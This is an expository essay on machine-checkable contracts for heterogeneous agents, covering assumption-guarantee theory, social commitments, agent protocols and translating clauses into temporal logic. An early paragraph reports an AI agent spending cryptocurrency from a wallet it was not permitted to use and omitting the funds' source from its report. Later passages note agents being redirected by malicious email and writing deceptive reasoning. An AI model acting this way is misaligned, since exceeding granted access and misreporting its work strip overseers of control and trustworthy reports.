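# Shared meaning, enforceability and expressiveness in machine-checkable contracts for different kinds of agents

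## What a machine-checkable contract between agents is

A machine-checkable contract states what each party may do, and under which assumptions, in a form that a program can evaluate. The parties are agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment they share with others. Software engineers have written contracts of this kind since the 1980s, and designers of embedded systems, such as the computers inside cars and aircraft, took up the idea in the 2000s. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to language-model agents, which buy things, book travel, move files and hire one another.

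Part of the interest in machine-checkable contracts comes from agents that have exceeded their permissions. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, a research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family spent test-network cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use on 26 June 2026, and left the source of the funds out of its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September. By October, OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents of unauthorised behaviour, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

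### Agents, traces and an invented sale

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as any AI system, including robots and groups of agents, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out without someone approving every step. An even wider definition is useful for contracts, because a shop's rule-based program with no learning can break a promise just as a language model can.

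A trace is the ordered record of actions and events in one run. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) represents it as a starting state followed by actions, observations and new states, ending with the agent's final decision. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use a sparser trace, with one position for each action of the agent, and record a tool's reply with the call that prompted it. They leave out the agent's reasoning because it affects the outside world only through the calls it leads to. Two agents with completely different internals can therefore leave the same trace, and a contract over traces treats them alike. This is the main reason a common contract is conceivable for agents of different kinds. However, such a contract cannot regulate anything the trace doesn't record, such as an intention.

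Take an invented sale. A buyer's assistant built on a language model orders goods from a seller's rule-based program, and a carrier's planner brings them to the door. The carrier trained its planner by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a numerical score. All three share five clauses:

1. Payments total at most 500 euros.
2. No payment happens before delivery.
3. Every complaint eventually gets an answer.
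4. The goods are of reasonable quality.
5. Two buyers who differ only in where they live get the same price.

These agents are heterogeneous in the ways that matter for a contract. Three companies made them. The assistant may act differently on the same message twice, while the seller's program follows fixed rules and the planner doesn't use language. Their abilities differ, and so do their goals. The buyer wants a low price, the seller a high one, and the carrier a short route. They also have different information. The planner has the parcel's location but no payment data, the seller can see the payments, and the assistant has only the messages it receives.

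### A contract as a set of permitted traces

In the simplest account, a contract is a set of permitted traces, or runs, and an agent complies if every trace it could produce is in that set. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) builds its theory on this idea. It treats both a requirement and a component as sets of runs, and the component complies if the requirement's set contains the component's. Requirements combine by intersection, so a new clause can only shrink the permitted set or leave it unchanged.

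The sale contract constrains the order of events and the running total of payments, neither of which can be determined from a single action. The trace "order, delivery, payment of 480 euros" satisfies clauses 1 and 2. If payment came before delivery, the trace would break clause 2, even though the actions and the sum would be the same. Payments of 300 and 250 euros would each satisfy clause 1 alone, but together they break it.

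The agent may choose any trace in the permitted set. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* similarly defines acceptable outcomes as a class that includes successful results, qualified abstentions and escalations to a human, and any member of the class will do. The assistant may pay in one sum or in three. It may also do nothing, because a trace without an order, a payment or a complaint breaks none of the five clauses. A buyer who wants the goods must add a clause that says so. The permitted set can thus differ from the acceptable set, which contains the traces the parties would in fact accept. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete.

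Clauses 4 and 5 do not fit the definition neatly. Clause 4 requires goods of reasonable quality, but nobody has yet settled which traces satisfy that. Clause 5 compares one buyer's run with another's, so a breach cannot be detected from a single run.

### Assumptions and guarantees

A set of traces alone does not show who is at fault. Suppose the carrier's system reports a delivery while the parcel is still in the depot, and the assistant pays. The trace breaks clause 2, but the assistant acted properly on the information it had.

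Contract theory handles this by splitting the contract into a pair. The assumption A is the set of traces on which a party's surroundings behave as it may expect. The guarantee G is the set of traces on which the party delivers what it owes. Write M for the set of traces the party can produce and ¬A for all traces outside A. Benveniste and colleagues then define compliance as

M ∩ A ⊆ G, which is the same as M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A.

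A party complies if every one of its possible traces is in G or outside A. A trace is outside A when the surroundings misbehaved, and the party then has no obligation on that trace. If the surroundings behaved, the trace must be in G, so the only breach is a trace inside A and outside G. The largest behaviour that complies is G ∪ ¬A, which is therefore the party's permitted set, as in the first picture.

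For the assistant, A might be "whenever the carrier reports a delivery, the goods have arrived", and G might be clauses 1 and 2. The false report puts the trace outside A, so the assistant has not breached the contract. But the definition applies to whole traces, so after one false report the assistant could spend 5,000 euros in the same run and still comply. The solution is to write several small contracts, each with its own assumption, and to make the spending limit unconditional. Benveniste and colleagues do this for a control unit watched by a monitoring unit. One contract guarantees the correct output as long as the control unit has no fault, and another guarantees that a certain unsafe output never occurs as long as the monitoring unit has no fault. Together they assume only that the two units do not fail at the same time.

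A condition is easy to put in the wrong part of a contract. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues refunds. That a policy service supplies valid authorisation data is an assumption, but a customer's request for a refund is a trigger, which belongs inside the guarantee and creates a duty during the run. Complaints in clause 3 are also triggers. If the seller's contract assumed that a complaint occurs, every run without one would fall outside A, and the seller would owe nothing in those runs.

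Clause 3 also shows why a checker needs more verdicts than yes and no. In Xiao and colleagues' system, a monitor (a program that reads the trace as it grows) leaves the verdict open while a required response is outstanding, because the response could still arrive. The monitor changes the verdict to broken only if the session ends without that response.

A contract can be checked for two properties before anyone signs it. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, call a contract consistent if some component can comply with it and compatible if some environment meets its assumption. Xiao and colleagues test consistency by checking that the set G ∪ ¬A is not empty, and compatibility by checking that A is not empty. For example, a contract is incompatible if its assumption requires the carrier to collect on Sunday and never to work on Sunday. No trace lies in A, so every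 component complies with the contract and it binds nobody.

The consistency check is weaker than it sounds, because G ∪ ¬A is empty only when G is empty and A excludes nothing. If clause 2 also required the assistant always to pay a deposit before delivery, no trace could satisfy both requirements, so G would be empty. But if the contract also assumed truthful delivery reports, it would still pass, because a trace with a false report lies outside A and so counts as permitted. The assistant cannot cause such a trace, because a component does not control its environment. Benveniste and colleagues refine their theory for this sort of reason, separating what a component controls from what it does not. An easy extra precaution is to check whether any trace lies in both A and G.

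### Prompts, rewards, norms and legal contracts

A prompt is text that an agent receives as input. The buyer could write "never pay before delivery" into the assistant's prompt, and the assistant would probably obey. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) explain in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that this is not enough because the agent may make mistakes, a malicious email may redirect it, or it may serve someone else's interests, and text alone cannot make it comply. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) cite earlier work in which language models often exceeded tight limits on their output. The three agents also could not share a prompt, because the seller's program and the carrier's planner do not take prompts.

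A contract is separate from the agents it binds. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family's agent that hires a travel agency's agent under a budget of 2,000 euros. The hired agent chooses the amounts and their order, and a separate program allows a booking only with a proof that spending stays within the budget. Without such a program, the contract is only text and enforces the budget no better than a prompt does.

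A reward function assigns numbers to what an agent does, and training pushes the agent towards a high total. This ranks traces, whereas a contract sorts them into permitted and forbidden. If the carrier's score gives points for speed and deducts some for a damaged parcel, enough speed makes up for the damage. A contract allows no such trade-off unless the parties write one in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that a reward which depends only on the current state cannot express preferences about how events unfold over time, which is the subject of Clause 2. A designer can get round this problem by storing the relevant history in the state, and the same paper lists temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, among the remedies. In any case, the planner can still pursue its reward within the limits the contract sets.

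Norms are more similar to contracts. Research on multi-agent systems describes norms as obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and Ye and Tan apply these categories directly to contracts, treating a spending limit as a prohibition and a required result as an obligation. Norms and contracts differ in who has to follow them and for how long. A norm against charging people by postcode applies to every seller, including those who never agreed to it, while Clause 5 applies to the parties to this sale because they adopted it. A contract also comes to an end. In Ye and Tan's scheme, it starts as a draft, becomes active, and finishes in exactly one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated.

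Benveniste and colleagues present technical contracts as a complement to legal ones. Blycha and colleagues observe that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent is generally not a legal person that could be held liable for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be. The buyer, the seller and the carrier may well want a legal contract as well as the checkable one, and a court does not have to accept a program's finding that someone broke clause 2.

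### Where the idea comes from

Bertrand Meyer coined the term "design by contract" in the 1980s, in connection with his programming language Eiffel. The method draws on Tony Hoare's logic for proving programs correct. Each routine has a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the routine must then satisfy. An invariant is a property that must still hold after every call. For example, a routine that deletes an item from a store may require that the store is not empty and guarantee that the item is gone afterwards. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that this makes large programs manageable because one component's postcondition can satisfy the next one's precondition.

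Meyer's conditions cover a single call, but systems engineers needed to cover whole runs, partly for commercial reasons. Benveniste and colleagues describe how carmakers and aircraft makers had come to buy entire subsystems from suppliers and then discovered errors late, when they put the parts together. The engineers wanted teams with different skills and tools to be able to work separately, with responsibility divided precisely between the companies, so they used pairs of assumptions and guarantees. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, 2018) later gave the field a unified treatment.

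This closely resembles a market of agents, except in how compliance can be checked. The maker of a brake controller can hope to prove in advance that all its behaviours lie in G ∪ ¬A, but nobody can list all the behaviours of a language model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* attributes this difficulty to specifications that consist of prompts instead of typed interfaces, and to execution that is partly random. The framework that paper builds on therefore requires compliance with a certain probability. Xiao and colleagues keep the strict definition but judge only the trace that a session actually produces, so their verdict is firm for that run but does not cover the next one.

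Multi-agent research has its own tradition of contracts, which began with the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which agents bid for tasks. Ye and Tan say that the protocol determined which agent should do a task, while their own contracts set the bounds within which the agent must do it.

AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, takes a different approach. Much of that work infers people's preferences from their choices and, where many people are involved, adds the preferences up. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this addition. If every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory, all people hold the same beliefs, and the system respects every unanimous preference, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premises and the programme.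 They argue that some options are incomparable even for one person, and that comparison between people is harder still. They also argue that optimising the total would be computationally intractable, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building such an impartial system has the incentive to do so.

They propose instead that each kind of AI system follow standards fitted to its role and negotiated by the people affected, much as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. Self-interested parties can accept this because each stands to gain and none has to share the others' values. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) concedes that in complex real cases one can seldom determine what the parties would agree to under ideal conditions, and it recommends approximations that take less time and effort. The proposal is also philosophical. It gives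 a reason to govern agents by agreed limits but no procedure for checking them, and its picture of a good assistant, one that respects the user's values and autonomy, looks much more like clause 4 than clause 1.

### Three requirements

The buyer, the seller and the carrier can rely on their five clauses only if the contract meets three requirements. Global interpretability means that every party and every checker reaches the same verdict from the same shared record. Enforceability means that someone can prevent a breach, or can detect it and respond with a consequence that matters. Expressiveness is the range of permitted sets that the contract language can describe. For this sale, the language would have to cover everything from a sum in euros to the reasonable quality of the goods.

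## Global interpretability: the same verdict for every party

A contract is globally interpretable if a public function maps the contract and the shared record to a verdict that is the same no matter who applies the function. This is a working definition, since the term has no standard one for contracts between agents. The closest criterion comes from *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999), which requires that it be possible to determine whether an agent acts consistently with the meaning of its messages. The working definition adds that everyone who checks must get the same answer.

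In symbols, let C be the contract, r the shared record and v the public function, so that v(C, r) is kept, broken or open. In practice each party i runs its own program vᵢ on its own copy of the record, rᵢ, which may have gaps. The contract is globally interpretable if, on every run,

vᵢ(C, rᵢ) = v(C, r) for every party and every checker i.

The equation can fail if the parties attach the contract's words to different events, calculate differently from the same events, or have different records. Global interpretability therefore requires shared vocabulary, shared rules of evaluation and shared evidence.

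### Vocabulary, rules and evidence

Clause 2 of the sale forbids payment before delivery. Suppose the parcel leaves the warehouse on Monday, the assistant pays on Tuesday, and the parcel arrives on Wednesday. If the seller takes "delivered" to mean dispatched and the buyer takes it to mean received, the seller will conclude that the clause was kept and the buyer that it was broken, even though both have the same record and apply their own definitions correctly. Naming the event that counts as delivery, such as the carrier's scan at the buyer's door, resolves the disagreement.

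Parties who agree on the words may still calculate differently. Clause 1 limits payments to 500 euros in total. Suppose the assistant pays 300 euros, gets 100 back for a damaged item, and pays another 280. This breaks the clause if the total is gross (580 euros) but not if it is net (480 euros). For clause 3, parties may disagree about when a run ends. Xiao and colleagues' monitor settles the verdict on an unanswered complaint when the session ends, but a checker that treats next week's messages as part of the same run would leave it open.

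Parties who agree completely on a contract's words and rules can still lack the evidence to check it. Checking clause 2 requires comparing the time of a payment with the time of a delivery. Neither the seller nor the carrier can reach a verdict alone, because the seller sees only the payment and the carrier sees only the delivery.

If all three conditions hold, the verdicts must match, but weaker conditions are sometimes enough. For example, when the parcel both leaves and arrives before the payment, the two meanings of "delivered" give the same result on that run. The parties also need to share only the part of the record that a clause depends on, so checking clause 1 requires the payments but not the parcel's route. One clause of a contract can therefore be globally interpretable while another is not.

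### Readable contracts, transparent models and common formats

Global interpretability is separate from human readability. A formula in temporal logic may mean nothing to the buyer and still give every checker the same verdict. Anyone can read clause 4, on reasonable quality, but two readers may disagree about whether a chipped plate meets it.

AI researchers also use "interpretability" for the study of what happens inside a model, such as which parts of a neural network respond to which concept. Checking a contract over traces doesn't require this, because the verdict depends only on recorded actions.

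A common message format is closer to what the parties need, but it isn't enough. In the late 1980s, a research effort funded by the US defence department produced KQML, a language in which agents could tell each other facts and ask questions. KQML gave agents a common syntax, but different projects then developed their own dialects, so agents from different makers could parse each other's messages but understand them differently.

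### The case against meaning based on beliefs

One response to the dialects was to give each type of message a formal meaning. FIPA, a standards body for agent software, based its standard on Arcol, a France Télécom language that defines messages by the beliefs and intentions of the agents. In Arcol, an agent may inform another of something only if it believes it and believes that the other does not. A seller who closes a negotiation by repeating the agreed price would break this rule, because the buyer already knows the price.

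In the late 1990s, Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge argued that definitions of this kind fail between independent agents. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If the meaning of a message rests on the sender's beliefs and intentions, then the sender's compliance depends on its inner state.
2. Outsiders cannot determine the inner state of an agent that someone else built.
3. Therefore outsiders cannot check whether the sender complies.

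Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treats this as the problem of testing whether a program respects a language's defined meaning whenever it uses the language. A language standard that nobody can test this way is of little use to companies with opposed interests, because nobody can establish which program was at fault when a deal goes wrong.

FIPA's rules make compliance depend on an agent's inner states. The claim that outsiders cannot determine those states is more open to dispute, and it rests on two grounds. First, the carrier is unlikely to publish its planner's code. Second, even the code might not show what the planner believes. According to Singh, the theories of the time did not uniquely determine an agent's beliefs even from full knowledge of how it was built. Wooldridge likewise says that nobody understood how to attribute mental states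 like FIPA's to programs. The carrier's planner, for example, has no list of beliefs in its memory. Requiring such a list would exclude most practical agents from the standard, but without that requirement the carrier can claim whatever belief suits it.

Wooldridge keeps inner states but replaces belief with a kind of knowledge that can be defined exactly for programs. A program's local state is its current position in the code and the contents of its memory. The program knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation in which it would have the same local state as it has now. In the language he proposes, an agent may inform another only of what it knows in this sense. Suppose the planner's local state would be the same whether the parcel was at the door or a scanner had misread a label in the depot. Then the planner doesn't know that the parcel has arrived and isn't allowed to report it.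 To check compliance, one translates the programs into formulas of temporal logic and tries to prove that the rule follows from them.

That deals with attribution, but the checker still needs the code. The definition is also very strict. The buyer's assistant is told of a delivery in a message, and its memory would be the same if the message were false. Unless the system rules out false messages, the assistant never knows that anything has arrived.

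### Public commitments

Singh proposes defining the meaning of a message by what its sender owes afterwards. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder intended, and in an online shop, a click on "submit" authorises the charge. Sending a message to another agent can similarly create a social commitment, a duty that one agent (the debtor) owes to another (the creditor) within a group they both belong to.

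Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, a collection of position statements, use a conditional form: the debtor commits to bring about one thing if another thing holds. In this form, clause 3 becomes

Commit(debtor: seller, creditor: buyer, if: complaint, then: answer).

The seller's program creates this commitment when it accepts the contract. As long as nobody complains, the seller has nothing to do. After a complaint, the seller discharges the commitment by answering. It might instead cancel the commitment, but Singh makes cancellation subject to further commitments, called metacommitments. One of these could allow the seller to cancel only if it refunds the full price. If the session ends after a complaint and the seller has neither answered nor cancelled, it has violated the commitment. Anyone with the record can follow these steps without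 knowing anything about the seller's program.

The approach also clarifies the carrier's false delivery report. In Singh's scheme, an agent that informs another of something commits to the receiver that the statement is true and that it believes the statement. It also commits to the group that it has reason to know such things when it says them. The carrier has broken the commitment to truth, whatever happened inside its planner. Other parties usually can't tell whether it was sincere, though contradictory statements made at about the same time could reveal that it wasn't.

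The contributors to Chopra and colleagues' collection agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social concepts, and that FIPA's language was unsuitable for specifying protocols in such systems. Several of them had developed the social approach themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the argument about compliance. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis recall in the collection that FIPA invited alternatives around 2001 but still adopted the model based on intentions as its standard a few years later.

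The same researchers raised objections to commitments. Frank Dignum argues in the collection that commitments only move the problem elsewhere. Anyone can work out what an agent owes, but they can't tell from this what the agent will do unless an institution regulates its behaviour and the agents accept that institution. This is a good objection to relying on commitments for enforcement, but a weaker objection to global interpretability, because the parties can agree that the seller has broken clause 3 even if nobody does anything about it.

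Jones and Artikis doubt that commitments alone are enough. They suggest that some protocols, such as those for negotiation and voting, may also need institutional power, meaning the standing to make something count. The sale needs it too, because only the carrier's scan should make the goods count as "delivered". If the seller could send a message with the same effect, clause 2 would protect nobody. This rule is not a promise by any party, so the contract has to state it separately.

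Jamal Bentahar says that listing every state a set of commitments can reach is computationally intractable. He would rather specify what is forbidden, which is generally a much smaller set, as clauses 1, 2 and 5 already do.

In his contribution to the collection, Singh gives up on a general language for all agents. He expects each community of users to set its own standard, because the meaning of a message depends on context. That works for a contract, since only the buyer, the seller and the carrier have to agree on what "delivered" means.

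### What a model's stated reasoning adds

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and others can read that reasoning if the operator discloses it. This seems to weaken the claim that outsiders cannot determine an agent's inner state.

It improves access, but the problem of attribution remains. The reasoning is text the model produces, like its other messages, and it may leave out what led to the action. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, cite a growing body of work in which language models struggle to express their own and other agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. A contract that depended on what the assistant believed would therefore still need a theory of how the assistant's text relates to its beliefs.

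An agent's written reasoning is more useful as evidence against it than in its favour. If the assistant writes that the parcel has not arrived and then pays, it is hard to argue that the carrier misled it. Blameless reasoning proves much less, since a deceptive agent could write the same words. The seller's rule-based program and the carrier's planner write no reasoning, so the shared meaning of the contract cannot depend on it. The parties can still require the assistant to log its reasoning. The duty to log would then be a public commitment, and anyone could check whether the log exists.

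### MCP and A2A as carriers of contracts

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) count two protocols among the developments that let agents with different owners find each other and trade: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) of 2024 and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) of 2025. MCP connects a model to tools and data sources. Each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally states the inputs it takes. A2A connects agents with one another. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* that A2A agents exchange messages over the web in JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard format for calling a function on another computer. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its identity, its capabilities, the kinds of input and output it handles and how others must authenticate themselves.

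These protocols let the buyer's assistant find the carrier, connect to it and parse its reply. If the reply contains a field "status" with the value "delivered", a schema can require that value to come from a fixed list, but it cannot ensure that all parties take "delivered" to mean the same event. The protocols alone also do not specify who owes what after a message, whether refunds reduce a total, or which record decides a dispute.

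Language-model agents write much of what they send each other in ordinary prose, which La Malfa and colleagues call inefficient and ambiguous. They cite a survey that attributes 37 per cent of failures in systems of such agents to misalignment or poor coordination between them. They also object that most designs assume every agent is a language model, which would exclude the seller's program and the carrier's planner. Part of their remedy is to use structured languages such as KQML. Because KQML has dialects, this would help only if the parties also agreed publicly on what each message commits its sender to.

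Mao and colleagues built a contract layer called SEMAP on top of A2A for teams of agents that write and check software. Each contract names a role, the inputs the role requires and the outputs it must produce. For example, a reviewer might need code and have to produce a review log. Every message identifies its sender and receiver and contains a list of typed objects, such as code or a reviewer's comment. The task moves through stages such as implementing and reviewing, and each move depends on whether a check passed.

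Teams using SEMAP had fewer failures than teams built on MetaGPT, an existing framework that assigns roles to agents. On a set of short programming problems, failures fell from 256 to 92 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek-V3. On larger tasks, which required building a whole program from a one-sentence request, they fell from 103 to 90 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 67 to 29 with DeepSeek-V3. Failures caused by misalignment between agents on these larger tasks fell from eight to none with DeepSeek-V3 but stayed at nine with GPT-4.1-nano.

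Explicit roles and typed messages thus seem to help, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the contracts, because Mao and colleagues introduced the contracts, message types and stages together and left separating their effects to future work. A language model, GPT-4o, classified the failures. The experiments also provide little evidence about heterogeneous agents, because Mao and colleagues report results for one underlying model at a time.

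Parties agree on whether a SEMAP contract has been met because it requires something easy to verify. Every party can see whether a review log exists, but a bad review also produces a log. A similar contract for the sale could require a delivery note before payment. The buyer, the seller and the carrier could then all confirm that the note exists and still disagree about whether the parcel arrived.

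### Records across company boundaries

Messages take time to arrive, so two honest companies can end up with different records. Suppose the seller offers the goods for 480 euros and then withdraws the offer, but the assistant accepts while the withdrawal is on its way. The assistant records "offer, acceptance, withdrawal", and the seller records "offer, withdrawal, acceptance". Under a rule that an acceptance binds if it comes before the withdrawal, the assistant concludes that the seller must deliver, and the seller concludes that it need not.

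Chopra and Singh (2009) point out in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* that commitments can become misaligned in this way simply because the system is distributed, and that earlier work had largely ignored the problem or assumed it away. They consider commitments aligned if, whenever a creditor infers a commitment, the debtor infers it too. The debtor may also infer a commitment that the creditor doesn't, which is harmless to the creditor because the debtor only believes that it owes more than the creditor expects. Global interpretability is stricter and rules out both mismatches.

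A better rule can sometimes solve the problem without a common log. The contract could make a withdrawal take effect only when the buyer acknowledges it. If each party's messages arrive in the order it sent them, both logs record the acknowledgement and the acceptance in the same order. In the example, the assistant accepted before it acknowledged anything, so both sides conclude that the seller must deliver.

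Events inside another company are harder to deal with. Ruan and Zhang, affiliated with a blockchain foundation, measure the problem by the share of links between services that a given party can observe. Say the sale runs over five links: assistant to seller, assistant to carrier, seller to carrier, seller to warehouse and carrier to depot. The buyer can observe the two that involve its own assistant, so its share is 2/5. The buyer cannot raise this share on its own, because one organisation cannot observe the links inside another. Ruan and Zhang propose recording all links on a public ledger, a database that everyone can read, which would bring the share to 1 for everyone. What happens inside each service would remain hidden unless special hardware was used to verify it.

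The share of links a party observes is only a rough guide to whether it can reach a verdict, because it gives every link the same weight. For clause 2, the buyer needs the times of the payment and the scan. It may have both while observing only two of the five links, and a party that observed four could still lack one of those times. For clause 5, on equal prices, the seller has the figures for both buyers, but each buyer has only its own. A public ledger could show each buyer both figures, but it would also show them to the seller's competitors.

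A shared ledger doesn't make its entries true either. If the carrier records a delivery that never happened, the buyer, the seller and any outside checker will all reach the same wrong verdict on clause 2. The parties can guard against this by tying the clause to an event that two of them witness. For example, "delivered" could mean that the carrier has scanned the parcel and the assistant has confirmed receipt with a digital signature. The seller would then need a copy of the signed message but no access to the carrier's log. However, the assistant could then delay payment by refusing to sign.

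## Clauses in ordinary language: translation, standards and judges

Suppose the carrier delivers twelve plates on time and one has a three-millimetre chip on its underside. The buyer and the seller can agree on these facts and still reach different verdicts on clause 4, because "reasonable quality" doesn't specify which facts matter or how much.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call clause 1 a rule and clause 4 a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what they did. The parties fix the limit of 500 euros when they sign, but an adjudicator decides what "reasonable quality" requires of a plate only when there is a dispute about one.

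Kaplow compares the two by cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because their authors have to work out answers for cases that haven't happened yet. Standards typically cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what they require, and so does the adjudicator. The comparison fits into one inequality. Let D be the extra cost of drafting the rule, a the extra cost of interpreting the standard each time someone decides how to act, and b the extra cost of each dispute under the standard. With n decisions and m disputes, the rule is cheaper overall if

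D < n·a + m·b.

Suppose a rule about plates costs 3,000 euros more to draft than the standard "reasonable quality", but the standard costs the seller an extra 0.20 euros per order for checking and an extra 40 euros per dispute. With 1,000 orders and 10 disputes, the standard adds 200 + 400 = 600 euros, so it is cheaper than the rule. With 10,000 orders and 100 disputes, it adds 6,000 euros, so the rule is cheaper. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often in much the same form.

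Kaplow also argues that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard that gets its content only later. A seller who can't predict how a chip will be judged may ship flawed plates and hope they pass, or throw away plates that any buyer would have accepted.

People often complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. If clause 4 became "no chip longer than two millimetres", the seller would break it with the chip on the underside, which this buyer may not mind, but could comply by delivering a flawless plate whose glaze leaches lead. This complaint tends to combine two questions that Kaplow separates, and returns to in an encyclopaedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012): how finely a law distinguishes between cases, and when it gets its content. A detailed rule could exempt the underside and ban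 lead, while an adjudicator applying a standard could consider only the length of the chip. The two-millimetre rule fails because it is crude. More detail would help, but detail costs money, and nobody can list every possible defect in advance.

### The cost argument when machines read and judge

Language models reduce the cost of interpreting standards, but they can also draft rules, so whether they favour standards depends on how far each cost falls. Suppose a model cuts the standard's extra checking cost to 0.01 euros per order and its extra dispute cost to 0.10 euros per dispute. For 10,000 orders and 100 disputes, the standard's extra costs fall from 6,000 euros to 110, below the 3,000 euros for drafting the rule. If the model also cuts the extra drafting cost to 50 euros, the rule is cheaper again.

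Interpretation doesn't become easier for every agent either. The buyer's assistant can interpret "reasonable quality", but the seller's rule-based program and the carrier's planner can't. They can't use clause 4 until someone turns it into a test or gives them a service that answers questions about it.

Such a service would change Kaplow's point about conduct. The seller could send the judge a photograph of the chipped plate before shipping it. If the judge would return the same verdict in a later dispute, the seller then knows what clause 4 requires of that plate, even though nobody has written it down. For the seller, the standard works much like a rule and becomes as easy to exploit, because the seller can send photographs of every doubtful plate and ship the worst ones that pass.

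Even if a model can interpret a clause quickly and at little cost, the parties may still disagree about what it means. If the buyer's model and the seller's model interpret clause 4 differently, each side has an answer but the dispute remains. The parties can deal with this by translating the clause into a formal language before they sign, or by appointing a single judge.

### Translation into a formal language

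A translation can be well formed and still wrong, even for a clause as simple as "no payment happens before delivery". Here are three candidates in temporal logic:

- ¬pay W deliver: no payment happens until there is a delivery, and there need not be one.
- ¬pay U deliver: no payment happens until there is a delivery, and there must be one.
- G(pay → F deliver): whenever a payment happens, a delivery happens at the same time or later.

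The W formula is correct for a single sale. The U formula counts a run in which nobody orders anything as a breach. The G formula lets the assistant pay first and wait for the goods, which clause 2 should prevent. It also forbids the normal trace "order, delivery, payment" unless another delivery follows. All three formulas pass a syntax check. They also pass a consistency check, because each has at least one trace that satisfies it. To find the mistakes, someone has to compare the traces each formula permits with those the parties meant to permit.

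Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) made a comparison of this kind in *Planetarium* for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems to a program that solves them. A PDDL problem file lists objects, their starting state and a goal. Each model received an English description and the definitions of the available actions, and had to write the file. One description, for example, has three blocks in two towers, and the goal is to turn each tower upside down. The dataset contains 145,918 descriptions with correct files, in three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. About 16,000 of these form the test set.

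Zuo and colleagues count a file as parseable if it is valid PDDL, solvable if some plan reaches its goal, and correct if it describes the same problem as the reference file. Different files can describe the same problem, so their program compares graphs instead of text. It turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds every fact that must hold once the goal is reached, and looks for a one-to-one match between the graphs. They prove that the program finds a match exactly when the two problems are equivalent.

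Of the files OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote without extra training, 96.1 per cent were parseable and 94.4 per cent were solvable, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. About three-quarters of its solvable files therefore described the wrong problem. A planning program would have returned a valid plan for each of these, with no sign that it was for a different task. Google's Gemma 2 27B had the highest share of correct files, 34.2 per cent, after training on the benchmark's own examples.

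*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, gives these two results as a range of 24.8 to 34.2 per cent and calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents. The range is easy to misread because it combines results from two different models, only one of which had extra training, and doesn't cover every model that Zuo and colleagues tested. All of those models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine principal claims the lowest rating for certainty.

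Many of the errors arose because models declared types for the objects, not because they misunderstood the task. PDDL files for the block and ball domains often declare types, but the definitions the models were given did not use them. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error. They suspect that the models were following their training data instead of the definitions supplied. This kind of error would still matter in a contract. If the parties define "delivered" as the carrier's scan at the door, but the translator uses the meaning seen most often in its training data, the clause is wrong even if the translator understood the sale.

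Clause 4 adds a difficulty that better models can't remove. Planetarium has a reference file for every description, but there is no reference formula for "reasonable quality". Translating it means writing a rule that will catch some harmless plates and miss some harmful ones. The parties can still get a shared verdict if they agree that the formal text prevails over the English, because every checker then evaluates the same formula. If the formula is bad, the permitted set will differ from the acceptable set. Before signing, the parties could collect twenty past deliveries on which they agree, some good and some bad, and check that the formula sorts them correctly. This wouldn't prove the translation right, but the first ordinary sale among them would expose a formula as wrong as the G formula.

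### How far models disagree over the same text

The parties could also leave clause 4 in English and have each side's model interpret it. Two studies from 2025 indicate how often the interpretations would differ. Both are about rules for how chatbots should answer, so their rates don't apply directly to sales of plates.

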